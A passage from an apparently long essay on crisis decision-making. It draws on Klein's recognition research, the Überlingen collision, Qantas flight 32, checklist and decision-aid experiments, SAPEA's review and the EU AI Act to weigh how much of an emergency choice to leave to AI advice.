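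Thunholm found that this method made planning about 20 percent faster. The plans were somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation, while groups using the conventional procedure kept closer to their doctrine's templates. The Swedish Army adopted a version of the method. The trials are good evidence that leaving out the comparison saves time without obvious harm to the plan, although a planning exercise cannot show which plan would have succeeded in the field.

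A two-week US Army experiment at Fort Leavenworth in 2003 adds weaker support. The officers estimated that the method took at least 30 percent less time than the standard one, but this was an impression rather than a measured comparison. They also noticed that they tended to rush through the mission analysis to get to the plan, which is worrying because the method's main advantage is supposed to be a better reading of the situation. Klein and Thunholm both helped develop the method and report the results, so independent trials would carry more weight.

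### What this view asks of AI

If the commander starts with their own option, the AI's main role is to help test it. Klein wanted decision aids that made situations easier to read and an option's problems easier to find. He thought that aids requiring officers to enter probabilities and ratings interfered with their skill. The Leavenworth officers seem to have agreed, since they asked for tools to help them picture the battlefield and never mentioned needing one to generate options. However, no tool in 2003 could have written three fluent plans in seconds.

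The US Navy had already built a system along these lines. In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for an attacking fighter. Some psychologists blamed the crew's expectation of an attack. Klein replied that if the crew had missed a real attack, experts would have blamed them for ignoring what they had reason to expect. He was more persuaded by testimony that the control room had not given the crew the information they needed to use their expertise. In response to the shooting, the Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS), whose products included a set of displays for a ship's captain and tactical action officer.

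The designers first watched experienced officers in simulated missions. Morrison and colleagues report that the officers confused aircraft numbers, recalled a descending aircraft as climbing, and sometimes kept to their first judgement of a threat regardless of new information. The last error is a serious problem for Klein's view, because recognition only helps if experts notice when the situation no longer matches the pattern they recognised.

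Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, explain that the displays mostly showed officers what was happening rather than recommending what to do. One plotted an aircraft's past height, speed and course, so that officers didn't have to remember them. Another listed the evidence for and against the aircraft being a threat, along with the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept either conclusion. A third drew each of the ship's preplanned responses as a bar marking the earliest and latest times it would work. Officers could also call up the raw data behind any of the displays.

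Eight expert Navy teams tested an early version, each running two scenarios with the new displays and two without. Morrison and colleagues found that with the displays, the teams spent less time asking each other what was going on, identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early, and took more defensive action against imminent threats. The researchers could not separate the effects of the individual displays. One display, which compared an aircraft with typical threats to help with recognition itself, was unpopular, and the designers dropped it.

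The duty officer with 20 minutes to decide about the wildfire could use a language model in much the same way. Suppose she has decided to evacuate the housing estate by the south road. She gives the model her plan and the situation report, and asks which facts in the report count against the plan, which assumptions it depends on, and what she should expect to see in the next ten minutes if she has misread the fire. A colleague can ask the model for other strategies and show them to her only if she rejects her own. She can also run Klein's premortem by asking the people on the call to suppose that the evacuation has failed and explain why.

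The comparison with TADMUS is limited because the Navy's displays took their evidence from the ship's sensors and their responses from agreed rules. A language model asked to simulate an evacuation writes a plausible story, which may leave out a traffic jam that matters. The duty officer can use the model's objections as questions for the police and the fire service, but she still needs their answers, or a proper traffic forecast, before she relies on the road.

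### When experience is a poor guide

Klein recommends comparing options instead of relying on recognition when the decision-makers are inexperienced or face a new situation, when they have plenty of time, when different parties are in conflict, and when someone will have to justify the choice. Most of these conditions apply to a crisis team in at least some emergencies. He also warns that recognition is a poor way to anticipate an opponent's worst move, which matters to a company under cyberattack.

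In 2009 he published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* with Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist best known for showing how intuition goes wrong. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what happens next, and the person has had long practice in it with feedback that showed when they were wrong. How confident people feel does not show whether either condition is met.

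House fires meet both conditions fairly well, because they behave in similar ways and an officer soon learns whether the water is working. ShadowBox Training argues that soldiers, doctors, police officers and industrial safety staff can get enough feedback too. That may be true of decisions they make every week, but a mayor may order one mass evacuation in a career, and may never find out whether keeping people at home would have led to fewer deaths. One person can also have good intuition about one part of a crisis and none about another. A fire chief probably has a good sense of where to put crews at a chemical leak, but she may have no basis for guessing what the chemical will do to the river. The team therefore has to ask, for each judgement, how often the person has made it before and found out the result.

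Testing one option at a time has a different problem when every option is bad. In *Decision Inertia*, Laurence Alison and colleagues (2015) studied emergency services responding to a simulated plane crash over a city. They define decision inertia as a commander's failure to act when struggling to choose between outcomes that seem equally bad. The commander keeps deliberating after further thought has stopped helping.

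Satisficing helps little here, because it depends on finding an option that is good enough. If people will probably die under every option, imagining each one in detail only gives the commander a reason to reject it and move on to the next. At some point she has to compare at least two options to find the least bad one. Asking an AI system for more strategies is likely to make things worse unless one of them is better than the options she already has, because each new proposal gives her more to deliberate about.

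It would be more useful to show the decision-maker how long she can still wait, as the bars on the Navy's display did. The hospital director with smoke approaching has two hours to decide whether to evacuate. After that, there isn't enough time to get every patient out, even if he never decided to keep them there.

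## The case for following a rehearsed protocol

A hospital can spare its director most of that dilemma by agreeing in advance when to evacuate. Suppose staff must start moving patients as soon as the forecast shows smoke reaching the building within five hours. The move takes four hours, which leaves a margin of one hour. The director only has to check the forecast, rather than find the nerve to give the order while colleagues argue that the wind may change.

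People who favour rehearsed protocols want the team to compare options months before a crisis, when it has time to ask a toxicologist about the gas and find out whether the bus company has enough drivers on a Sunday. A mayor and a police chief may disagree about clearing a district on the basis of a forecast, and it is better for them to settle that before the fire season than during a fire. Residents can also read the protocol and object to it in advance, which they can't do with a strategy that a chatbot writes during the crisis.

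Stress is another reason to decide early. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, the plan for a hospital study, notes that stress affects attention and recall, so written steps may help most in an emergency. Language models arguably strengthen the case, because a team that has decided nothing beforehand can keep asking for more strategies until time runs out.

### What a protocol contains

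A usable protocol has five parts. The example is for the tunnel operator who has 90 seconds to act.

| Part | What it settles | Tunnel fire |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which observation starts the response | Smoke on any camera |
| Immediate actions | What to do, and in what order | Close both entrances, set the fans, call the fire service |
| Owner | Who acts without asking permission | The operator on shift |
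| Exit condition | When the protocol ends, and who decides next | The fire commander arrives and takes over |
| Instruction for a poor fit | What to do if an assumption fails | If the fans don't start, direct people on foot to the emergency exits |

The trigger has to be something two people would report the same way. "A serious fire" is a poor trigger because the operator must first decide what counts as serious. Naming an owner matters just as much, since an operator who has to call a manager for permission may use up the 90 seconds waiting. Teams can easily forget the exit condition because they write protocols with the first few minutes in mind. Without one, staff may still be carrying out the first steps after the emergency has changed.

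### Setting an evacuation trigger

Planners can work out an evacuation trigger backwards from the time people need to leave. Suppose warning a housing estate takes 20 minutes and clearing it takes another 70. The planners add a margin of half an hour, which makes two hours, and assume that a wildfire in strong wind will advance at 4 kilometres an hour. The trigger is then a line on the map 8 kilometres from the estate. When the fire crosses it, the duty officer orders the evacuation, so she doesn't have to use her 20 minutes of decision time to decide whether to evacuate.

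The trigger will also fail if the fire moves too fast. At 6 kilometres an hour, the fire covers the 8 kilometres in 80 minutes, ten minutes less than the estate needs even without the margin. The protocol should include a second instruction for very fast fires, such as sending people who cannot leave in time to a nearby refuge.

A flood trigger can use a river gauge in the same way. If high water takes five hours to travel from the gauge to the town, and clearing the low streets takes three, the town has two hours to spare. A gauge farther upstream would give more warning but a poorer forecast, because tributaries join the river below it.

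Early triggers cause more unnecessary evacuations. Planners can use the break-even probability described earlier to decide how many to accept. If the losses are the same as in the gas example, the trigger is worth using as long as more than one in ten fires that cross the line would reach the estate. But each false alarm may do more harm than the last, since residents who have left twice unnecessarily may not leave a third time. Planners should revisit the figures after every evacuation.

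### What checklists changed in simulated surgery

Operating-room crises happen often at large hospitals, but any one surgeon or anaesthetist rarely faces one, much as a mayor rarely has to order a mass evacuation. *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga, Bader, Wong and colleagues, 2013) tested whether written checklists help in these conditions. The crises included cardiac arrest and massive bleeding, and NEJM Clinician also lists anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and air embolism (air in the bloodstream).

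Seventeen teams from three American hospitals worked through 106 scenarios in a simulated operating room. Each team used checklists for a randomly assigned half of its scenarios and worked from memory for the rest, so the researchers could compare each team's performance with and without checklists. According to Becker's ASC's *Study: Surgical Checklists Improve Safety in OR Crises*, the teams missed 6 percent of the steps with checklists and 23 percent without them. Ninety-seven percent of the participants said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

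*Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* reviews other simulations in which checklists and similar aids also helped. In a simulated intensive care unit, checklists raised the number of key actions taken from seven to nine. On a simulated surgical ward, a written aid cut the share of critical steps that staff missed from 33 to 10 percent.

These results are good evidence that skilled people forget steps under pressure and that a written list of those steps prevents much of the forgetting. They are weaker evidence that a city should write protocols for floods. The trial measured completed steps in a simulator rather than patient survival, although the steps came from established medical practice and so probably matter. Cardiac arrests also resemble one another much more than floods do. The closest equivalents to these medical steps in a crisis team's work are the tasks that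 recur in every emergency, such as warning residents, closing roads and opening shelters.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

A protocol also needs a rule for which instruction to follow when two conflict. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at right angles to each other, both at about 36,000 feet, towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. The fullest account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators.

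One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and he spent much of the last five minutes on a third aircraft, a delayed airliner. Maintenance work had removed the visual collision warning from his radar screens, and he didn't know it was missing. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich, but the telephone lines were down.

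Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and works independently of ground controllers. It first warns the crew of traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken instruction to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

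Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews heard the traffic warning. Seven seconds later the controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly, and the instructor in command ordered the descent. As the descent began, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed at once. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down.

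The controller, who knew nothing of the advisories, repeated his instruction. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but he didn't hear them. TCAS then instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb faster, and the copilot spoke up again. The two aircraft collided while both were descending, and all 71 people aboard died.

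Either source of advice alone would probably have prevented the collision. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have kept the aircraft apart if TCAS had not reacted. It also assumed that the Tupolev crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

The crew had no clear rule for choosing between them. Their operating manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory, but elsewhere it described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. International guidance left pilots free to use their best judgement. Neither crew had rehearsed such a conflict. The Boeing pilots had practised with TCAS in a simulator, but never in a scenario where it contradicted a controller, and the Tupolev crew had no simulator training with it.

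### Why the machine prevails there, and why a chatbot should not

Three months after the accident, the investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory whatever a controller told them before, during or after it. Pilots would have to keep following it until TCAS signalled that the conflict was over, unless doing so was too dangerous. In 2004 the investigators added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, took much the same position, holding that advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding a collision with terrain.

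The BFU's reason was that the crew has no better basis for a decision in those seconds. The two aircraft were closing at about 365 metres a second in the dark, so neither crew could judge the distance by eye until the last few seconds. The controller could not have seen the Boeing's descent on his radar screen until about 16 seconds after the advisory.

The other reason is that each crew's safety depends on the other crew obeying. TCAS instructed the Boeing's crew to descend on the assumption that the Tupolev would climb. Once the Tupolev descended instead, the Boeing crew's compliance brought the two aircraft closer in height, and the gap shrank further when the Boeing's captain followed a second instruction to descend faster. A pilot who overrides TCAS therefore also removes its protection for people in the other aircraft.

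The rule suits a machine with one narrow task, which engineers can test against a defined set of encounters. TCAS keeps aircraft apart, which everyone involved wants, by choosing among a few vertical manoeuvres.

An AI proposal to evacuate a district by the south road is a very different kind of advice. It trades the safety of residents against that of the crews, and people may reasonably disagree about the trade. Nobody can have tested the model on this emergency. The team often has a better basis for a decision than the model, because the police can see the road. Nothing coordinates the proposal with the one in the next county, where another team's chatbot may have proposed the same road for its own residents.

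Crisis teams still need a rule for which instruction prevails. On this view, an agreed protocol stands until its owner, or someone the protocol names, finds that one of its conditions has failed. A more attractive AI proposal is not enough to override the protocol, because the team would then be back to choosing among strategies during the emergency.

### When the procedures pile up

Qantas flight 32 shows the limits of this approach. On 4 November 2010 an engine on the Airbus A380 burst about four minutes after take-off from Singapore, with 469 people on board. The debris cut through structures and systems across the aircraft. The aircraft's monitoring system, ECAM, detects faults and displays the steps for dealing with each one. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* lists faults affecting the slats, ailerons, spoilers, brakes, fuel system and centre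 of gravity.

*In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes how the crew handled all these procedures. The first, for an overheating engine, required them to reduce the damaged engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. A fire warning then appeared for a second or two, and the 30 seconds started again. The crew decided to shut the engine down and tried to discharge both of its fire extinguisher bottles, but got no confirmation that either had worked.

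No procedure could specify how much of this the crew should do before landing. They considered returning at once, climbing or holding, which means circling in an assigned area. They chose to hold because the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, and they kept reviewing that decision. Working through the procedures took about 50 minutes. Meanwhile, the second officer walked into the cabin to look at the damage and saw fuel leaking from the left wing.

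Later messages concerned the fuel system. The crew had begun one fuel transfer as part of the engine failure procedure but decided against any more because they could not be sure that the system was intact. They also had trouble calculating the landing distance because so many systems had failed at once. They tested how the aircraft handled before the approach and again each time they changed its configuration for landing. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

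The pilots largely followed the manual, doing most of what ECAM displayed. The ATSB points out that training and the manufacturer's procedures required them to complete certain tasks before trying to land. They used their own judgement to decide the order of the work, how long they could safely spend on it and how to handle the few steps that might do harm. Three extra pilots were in the cockpit to help, but the investigators thought the captain and first officer would probably have responded in a similar way without them.

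The Tupolev's commander and the Qantas crew both departed from a machine's instructions, but only the Qantas crew's decision was reasonable. They had evidence that the procedure might no longer suit the aircraft and time to discuss it, and nobody outside the aircraft was relying on them to move the fuel. The Tupolev's commander had seconds to decide and no sign that TCAS was faulty, and the Boeing's crew needed him to climb. A crisis team can ask anyone who wants to abandon a protocol what evidence they have that it may no longer fit, whether there is time to discuss it, and who is relying on them to follow it.

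Protocols can also help in situations they don't fully cover. After the A380 landed, another engine would not shut down, and the airport's fire service had no procedure for stopping it. But international guidance specified how far firefighters should stay from a running engine, at least 7.5 metres from the intake and 45 metres from the rear. They stopped the engine about three hours after the landing by filling it with foam.

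### What this view leaves to AI

AI can first help by detecting that a trigger has been met. An ordinary program can compare a river gauge reading with an agreed level more predictably than a language model can. A language model is more useful when the trigger has to be recognized in text, such as several emergency calls that describe the same chemical smell in different words. It should show the calls to the duty officer, who can confirm in a few seconds that they match the trigger.

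Before the Überlingen crash, an audible collision warning sounded in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before impact, but only once, and nobody heard it. The BFU recommended that such warnings continue until the controller acknowledges them, and that the workstation show when the warning system is unavailable. A crisis team's alarms need both features too. Otherwise, staff may take a broken detector's silence to mean that all is well.

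AI can also find the right protocol, which would help the city whose staff cannot remember all of its more than 100 plans. The tool should open the approved page rather than summarize it, because a summary may leave out a step or change the order, and the team would then no longer be following the protocol it rehearsed.

Checking whether the protocol fits the situation is harder. The team can give the model the protocol's assumptions and the latest situation report, and ask which assumptions the report contradicts. If the evacuation plan depends on the south road and a lorry has overturned there, the model may spot the conflict before a tired officer does. But a model asked to find problems will usually find some, and a team given a list of 15 minor doubts could abandon a sound plan. Each warning should therefore name the assumption and quote the line in the report that contradicts it, and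 the protocol's owner should make the decision.

The team asks for new strategies only when the protocol ends, or when its instruction for situations it doesn't fit also fails. Even then, parts of the protocol may apply. If the south road is closed, the team needs another route, but it can keep the agreed warning message and shelters. Three strategies for moving 800 people without that road are easier to check than three complete responses to the fire.

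The tunnel operator gets no new strategies under this arrangement because he has no time to use them. The water company has six hours to respond to contamination, so it can follow its protocol to close the intake and warn the hospitals, then use AI proposals to plan the next two days.

### Rehearsing with AI in the exercise

Teams that expect to use AI in a crisis should rehearse with it, using the same screens and deadlines they would have in a real emergency. The first scenario should be one the protocol covers well, so that the organisers can see whether staff follow the agreed steps or start asking the chatbot for something better. If staff turn to the chatbot, the protocol may be poor, or they may not know it well enough.

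In the next scenario, the organisers plant a wrong AI proposal. It might send buses over a bridge that the situation report lists as closed, or tell residents to leave when the protocol for a chemical leak requires them to stay indoors. The second kind recreates the conflict that neither crew had practised before Überlingen. The team should be able to find the mistake with the information and time it has. Organisers should record who noticed it and how long that took. They should also record whether that person objected firmly enough to change the decision, because the Tupolev's copilot raised the right point twice without effect.

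Some of the proposals in the exercise have to be good. If every one contains a planted error, staff will learn to reject whatever the AI produces, and the exercise will still look like a success. The organisers should also not tell staff in advance which scenarios contain errors. Afterwards, they should explain every error and delete the proposals that contained them, so that nobody finds one in a shared folder during a real fire.

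The team should rehearse losing the system at least once. An obvious failure, such as a dead internet connection, shows whether staff can find the paper copy of the protocol. A hidden failure is a harder test. The organisers might freeze the feed from the river gauge while the screen still looks normal, and time how long it takes someone to ask why the water level has not changed.

Another scenario can set off several protocols at once, as happened on Qantas 32. Suppose a wildfire calls for evacuating an estate while smoke from a burning warehouse calls for keeping the same people indoors. The AI may correctly find both protocols but be unable to decide which comes first. If the team can't decide either, the planners have found a missing priority rule during a rehearsal, when little is at stake.

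Organisers can use the surgical trial's design to test whether the AI helps. Each team handles half of the scenarios with the AI and half without it, in random sequence, while observers count missed steps and the minutes until the team gives its first order. One town's crisis team will run too few scenarios to produce a reliable percentage, but several towns could pool their results.

These exercises need repeating. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence*, a randomised study of surgical teams, links the gradual loss of skills and knowledge after training to uneven adherence to best practice in a crisis. AI is another reason to repeat them, because a supplier may update the model between exercises. The sole employee of an emergency office can't stage a full simulation after every update, but she can spend 20 minutes running last year's scenarios through the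 new version and checking whether it still finds the right page.

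## How much of the choice to leave to the machine

Before a team can rehearse with an AI system, somebody has to decide what the system may do. It can eliminate options, rank the rest or pick the best one, or it can supply facts and leave those decisions to people. Supporters of the fourth view want the organisation to settle this in advance, so that the system's role doesn't depend on how a tired officer words the prompt.

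How much to leave to the machine can differ from one stage of a decision to the next. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, divide decisions into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The US Army's THAAD system, which intercepts ballistic missiles, automates much of the first three stages, but a person controls the fourth. For decisions that put lives at risk, the three researchers would automate the first two stages heavily and the third only moderately, so that a person still makes the final choice.

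Most of the disagreement is about the third stage. Some researchers want the machine to discard weak options and rank the others, because people choose better from a short list. Others want it to present the evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

### Letting the machine shorten the list

Most decision aids help only if people know when to follow or overrule them, which is hard to judge in 20 minutes. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to remove the need for that judgement. The system blocks some actions, and the person has to choose from the rest, called the action set.

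The system was tested with a wildfire game on a map of 100 tiles. At each turn, the fire may spread from burning tiles to their healthy neighbours, more easily where the trees are dense. The player picks one burning tile and puts it out with water. A burning tile that isn't watered burns out after three turns. Once nothing is burning, the player's score is the number of healthy tiles left.

An AI agent, trained on 150,000 simulated games, scores each burning tile by how much forest the player can expect to save by watering it next. The system rescales these scores so that the worst tile gets 0 and the best gets 1. The best tile is always in the action set, and any other tile *a* joins it if

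*q(a)* + *W* ≥ 1 − *ε*

Here *q(a)* is the rescaled score, *ε* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much freedom the player has, and *W* is a small random bonus. Suppose four tiles score 1, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.6. If *ε* is 0.1 and we ignore the bonus, the player can choose any of the first three. If *ε* is 1, the player can choose any burning tile, and if it is 0, the player almost always has to take the AI's first choice.

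Because of the random bonus, a small change in *ε* can change the average result only by a limited amount, so the researchers can search for the best setting efficiently. They try the middle of each range of values, drop the ranges that do clearly worse than the best one, and split the others in half. At one end of the scale the AI effectively plays alone, and at the other the person does, so the best setting cannot do worse on average than either. Players don't have to work out when to trust the AI, because the trials have already set how much choice they get.

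The researchers recruited 1,600 people online, and each played ten games. At the best setting, with *ε* at about 0.1, players had 29.65 percent fewer tiles catch fire than unaided players, who could water any burning tile, and 2.31 percent fewer than the AI agent alone. For every 100 tiles that unaided players lost, the AI alone lost about 72 and aided players about 70. Most of the improvement came from the AI, but the players' small contribution was statistically significant.

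The idea comes from earlier systems that help experts classify things, such as what an image shows. These systems offer a prediction set, a short list of possible answers, and the expert has to pick one. According to Straitouri and colleagues, experts who use such systems classify more accurately than the experts or the software alone. A crisis team could use a prediction set to identify a chemical from callers' descriptions of its smell. That question has one right answer, which the laboratory will eventually supply, so the developers can check how often their lists contain it.

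Developers can't check a list of strategies in the same way. Finding the best *ε* took 16,000 games with known results, and no city orders enough evacuations to repeat that. The researchers also acknowledge that the players were members of the public playing a toy game rather than fire officers at a real fire.

A more serious problem is that a person cannot choose an option outside the set, even for a good reason. In the game this hardly mattered because the player and the AI agent saw the same map. In a real emergency, the duty officer may know that a farmer has just opened a gate onto a second road out of the estate. If the software has already discarded every plan that uses that road, she can't act on what she knows.

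A crisis team can still adopt a milder version. The software removes only the options that break a hard constraint the team has agreed on, such as the number of ambulances, and lists them separately with the reason for each. Anyone who knows a reason no longer holds can restore the option. Discarding options by score needs much more evidence. The scores in the game came from an agent that had played it many thousands of times, whereas a chatbot that rates an evacuation plan eight out of ten may not be basing that rating on any record of past evacuations.

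### Asking for evidence and no recommendation

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which the person suggests the options. The system supplies "evidence to support or refute human judgements" and sets out what the person would give up by choosing one option over another. The usual system does the opposite, recommending a decision and then explaining why it is right. *A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025) describes Miller's argument that people often don't engage with these explanations and end up relying on the system too much or too little.

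In the ammonia leak at the cold store, the team leader is inclined to keep people indoors and asks the system about that option. The system reports that the gas is forecast to pass within the hour, which favours staying in, but that last week's storm broke windows in 40 of the nearest homes. It also reports that evacuating those streets would put residents in the open for about ten minutes. It does not rank the two options. If the leader then asks about evacuating only the 40 homes, the system gives the evidence on that too.

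Koon calls such tools pre-conclusive, because they stop before the conclusion. He also wants people to be able to direct them, so that a leader worried about one street can examine it without reading a general assessment. His paper is an argument and reports no experiment, but it identifies a weakness in the case for narrowing. When an AI system beats people on one narrow measure, an organisation has a reason to rely on it more. Over time, people may stop considering whatever the measure omits and become unable to notice the omission. The wildfire game measured only how many tiles burned. A town that chose its software on that basis might save more buildings and never find out that its plans regularly helped people without cars last.

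Some experiments support this approach. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) review their own studies, including one on airline pilots who had to divert to another airport. One version of the software recommended an airport. A second version gathered the relevant information into a table, kept it up to date and highlighted possible problems at each nearby airport. Pilots accepted the second version more readily, relied less on wrong advice when using it, and took about as long to decide.

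The similar decision times weaken the objection that evidence-only advice leaves a hurried team with too much to do. Checking a recommendation also takes time. The pilots told the researchers that they would not trust AI blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation. That makes a bare recommendation hard to use well, since a pilot who neither trusts nor checks it has no good way to act on it.

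Decisions became faster only when pilots had both the table and a recommendation. They had been following the evidence before the recommendation arrived, so they could quickly see whether it made sense. This suggests a compromise for a crisis team with several hours, like the water company's. Staff could follow a table of tankers, hospitals and laboratory results from the start, and ask for a recommendation only once they knew the situation well enough to judge the recommendation. However, the result may not apply to a mayor, because pilots already know what makes an airport unsuitable.

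Zhang and Reicherts also describe a test with a language model, in which people chose investment funds for a client. One version recommended a selection. The other asked people to write down their own plan and reasons, then commented on what they might have missed. With the second version, people built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades, and seemed to feel more responsible for the result. But they found the recommendations easier to act on and better for getting new ideas, and they were evenly split on which version they preferred. Some participants had also settled on their plan before the comments came, and found it hard to work them in.

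A team that has thought of only one response to a flood may therefore be worse off if its AI never proposes another. Miller's arrangement can still allow such proposals, since the team can ask for unranked options first and then for evidence on each, but it excludes using the AI to decide which option is best.

### What happened when the aid was wrong

Researchers compared these forms of advice long before language models existed. The most useful experiment for a crisis team was published by Ericka Rovira and colleagues in 2007, and Parasuraman and colleagues describe it in detail. Participants in a simulated battle had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. An automated aid gave them either an unranked list of possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, a ranked list of all the pairings, the top three, or only the top one.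 Its advice was right 80 percent or 60 percent of the time, depending on the condition.

When the advice was right, all the forms made decisions more accurate. The single best choice helped most, followed by the top three, the full ranking and then the plain facts. Ranked advice also made decisions significantly faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three ranked forms, including the full ranking, but not with the unranked list. In an earlier air defence experiment, Crocoll and Coury (1990) found a similar difference between recommending an identification and only reporting a target's status.

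The damage was also worse with the more reliable aid. People who receive good advice four times out of five have less reason to check it, so they are less prepared when it is wrong.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder tested how two kinds of display affected pilots' handling of in-flight icing. Each of 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had a status display, which shows the condition of the aircraft, nine had a command display, which shows the pilot what to do, and nine had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no display, especially with the command display and when the icing was unfamiliar.

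| Experiment | Form of advice | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rovira and colleagues | Unranked list with facts | Some gain in accuracy | No sharp fall in accuracy |
| Rovira and colleagues | Full ranking, top three or best choice | Larger gain, and faster decisions | Sharp fall in accuracy |
| Sarter and Schroeder | Status display | Better handling of the icing | Worse than no display |
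| Sarter and Schroeder | Command display | Better handling of the icing | Worse than no display, by a larger margin |

The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether information alone is safe. A likely explanation is that Rovira's participants could still read the distances themselves, while Sarter and Schroeder's pilots received false information about the ice. Withholding a recommendation protects people from a machine's bad judgement, but protects them much less from bad information. An evaluative AI that lists the evidence for using the south road but omits the police report of a fallen tree could mislead a team as badly as a recommendation could.

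Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That is probably too cautious as a general rule, because ranked advice did better whenever it was right. The break-even reasoning used for evacuations also applies to choosing between a ranking and plain facts. If the ranking is right 80 percent of the time, it is worthwhile as long as the extra harm from a wrong ranking is less than four times the gain from a right one. At 95 percent, the limit is 19 times. But a wrong ranking does more harm when the aid is more reliable, because people check it less. The harm also varies greatly between tasks. A mistake in ranking pick-up points for 40 buses makes some people wait longer, while a mistake in ranking evacuation routes may send the buses towards the fire.

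A city could therefore let the machine rank options for frequent tasks with moderate stakes, where staff can count how often the rankings are right, but have it present only unranked evidence for the choice of overall strategy. The city could also change how much it leaves to the machine during an emergency, for example by allowing a recommendation when staff are overloaded. Parasuraman and colleagues favour this approach, called adaptive automation, as a way to avoid the loss of skill and awareness that comes with a fixed division of work. Critics reply that it makes systems less predictable. A crisis team would at least need to always know which arrangement is in force.

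### Whose safety comes first

Some parts of the choice are value judgments, which an AI system can't settle however reliable it is. In the wildfire game every tile counted the same, but in a town one tile may hold a care home and the next a car park. Any AI system that ranks responses to a real fire has to weigh the care home against the car park, and the crew's safety against the residents'. If the leader hasn't set those weights, the ranking will still depend on them, and nobody on the team will know what they are.

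SAPEA, a group of European academies that advises the European Commission, reached a similar conclusion when the Commission's emergency centre asked it to review the evidence. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) finds that AI does well at standardised tasks with plenty of data, such as forecasting floods and assessing damage from satellite images. It finds AI poorly suited to new situations, to places whose circumstances vary widely, and to moral choices and trade-offs.

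SAPEA gives several reasons for keeping moral choices away from AI. The values involved are abstract and hard to express in a form software can use. People who disagree about them have to negotiate, and a machine cannot take part in democratic deliberation on anyone's behalf and probably has no mandate to do so. SAPEA adds that leaders who routinely hand over hard choices may lose the ability to make them.

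A defender of AI ranking could fairly answer that a mayor at three in the morning is not deliberating democratically either. Asking the council to set priorities in advance addresses this better than leaving them to a model. The council might decide, for instance, that people who cannot leave unaided go first even if this slows the evacuation as a whole. During the fire, the software can calculate the delay, such as 30 more minutes before the last street is clear. SAPEA accepts that optimisation tools can handle trade-offs between several objectives, but the tools can do so only after people have said how much each objective matters.

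SAPEA's finding about new situations is less secure. Much of the evidence concerns models that learn from historical data about one kind of hazard. These models may go wrong when the climate or the river changes, though SAPEA notes recent progress in forecasting rare tropical cyclones. It found little research on language models in crises and drew mostly on work from other fields. The working group also had less than six months. It started from the position that AI should support human judgement, so its support for human control is partly an assumption of the review.

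People also have trouble with new situations, which may not meet the conditions for trusting intuition. A mayor facing her first chemical leak may have less information about it than the model does, but she can send someone to look, phone the factory or admit that the plan rests on a guess. SAPEA warns that some AI models are overconfident exactly when conditions have moved away from their training data, so a confident answer is not evidence that the situation resembles that data.

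### What European law requires

European Union law will also limit how far organisations can leave some emergency decisions to AI. The AI Act places the strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Point 5(d) of its Annex III puts three emergency uses in that class: evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching first responders or setting their priority, and triaging patients.

Software that drafts evacuation strategies is not obviously on this list. SAPEA explains that classification depends on what the system is for, and that general tools for early warning or situational awareness fall outside point 5(d) unless they directly affect dispatch. A chatbot that compares sheltering with evacuation would therefore probably not be high-risk under that point. It probably would be if it also assigned ambulances to streets as part of each strategy and the supplier sold it for that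 purpose. An ordinary language model is not high-risk in itself, but a company that builds one into dispatch software has to meet the high-risk requirements for the finished product. AI that a member state uses for national security is exempt, which could matter after a terrorist attack.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed for human oversight. Operators must be able to monitor the system, understand it and intervene. SAPEA reads this as ruling out fully autonomous decisions in high-risk tasks, even when time is short.

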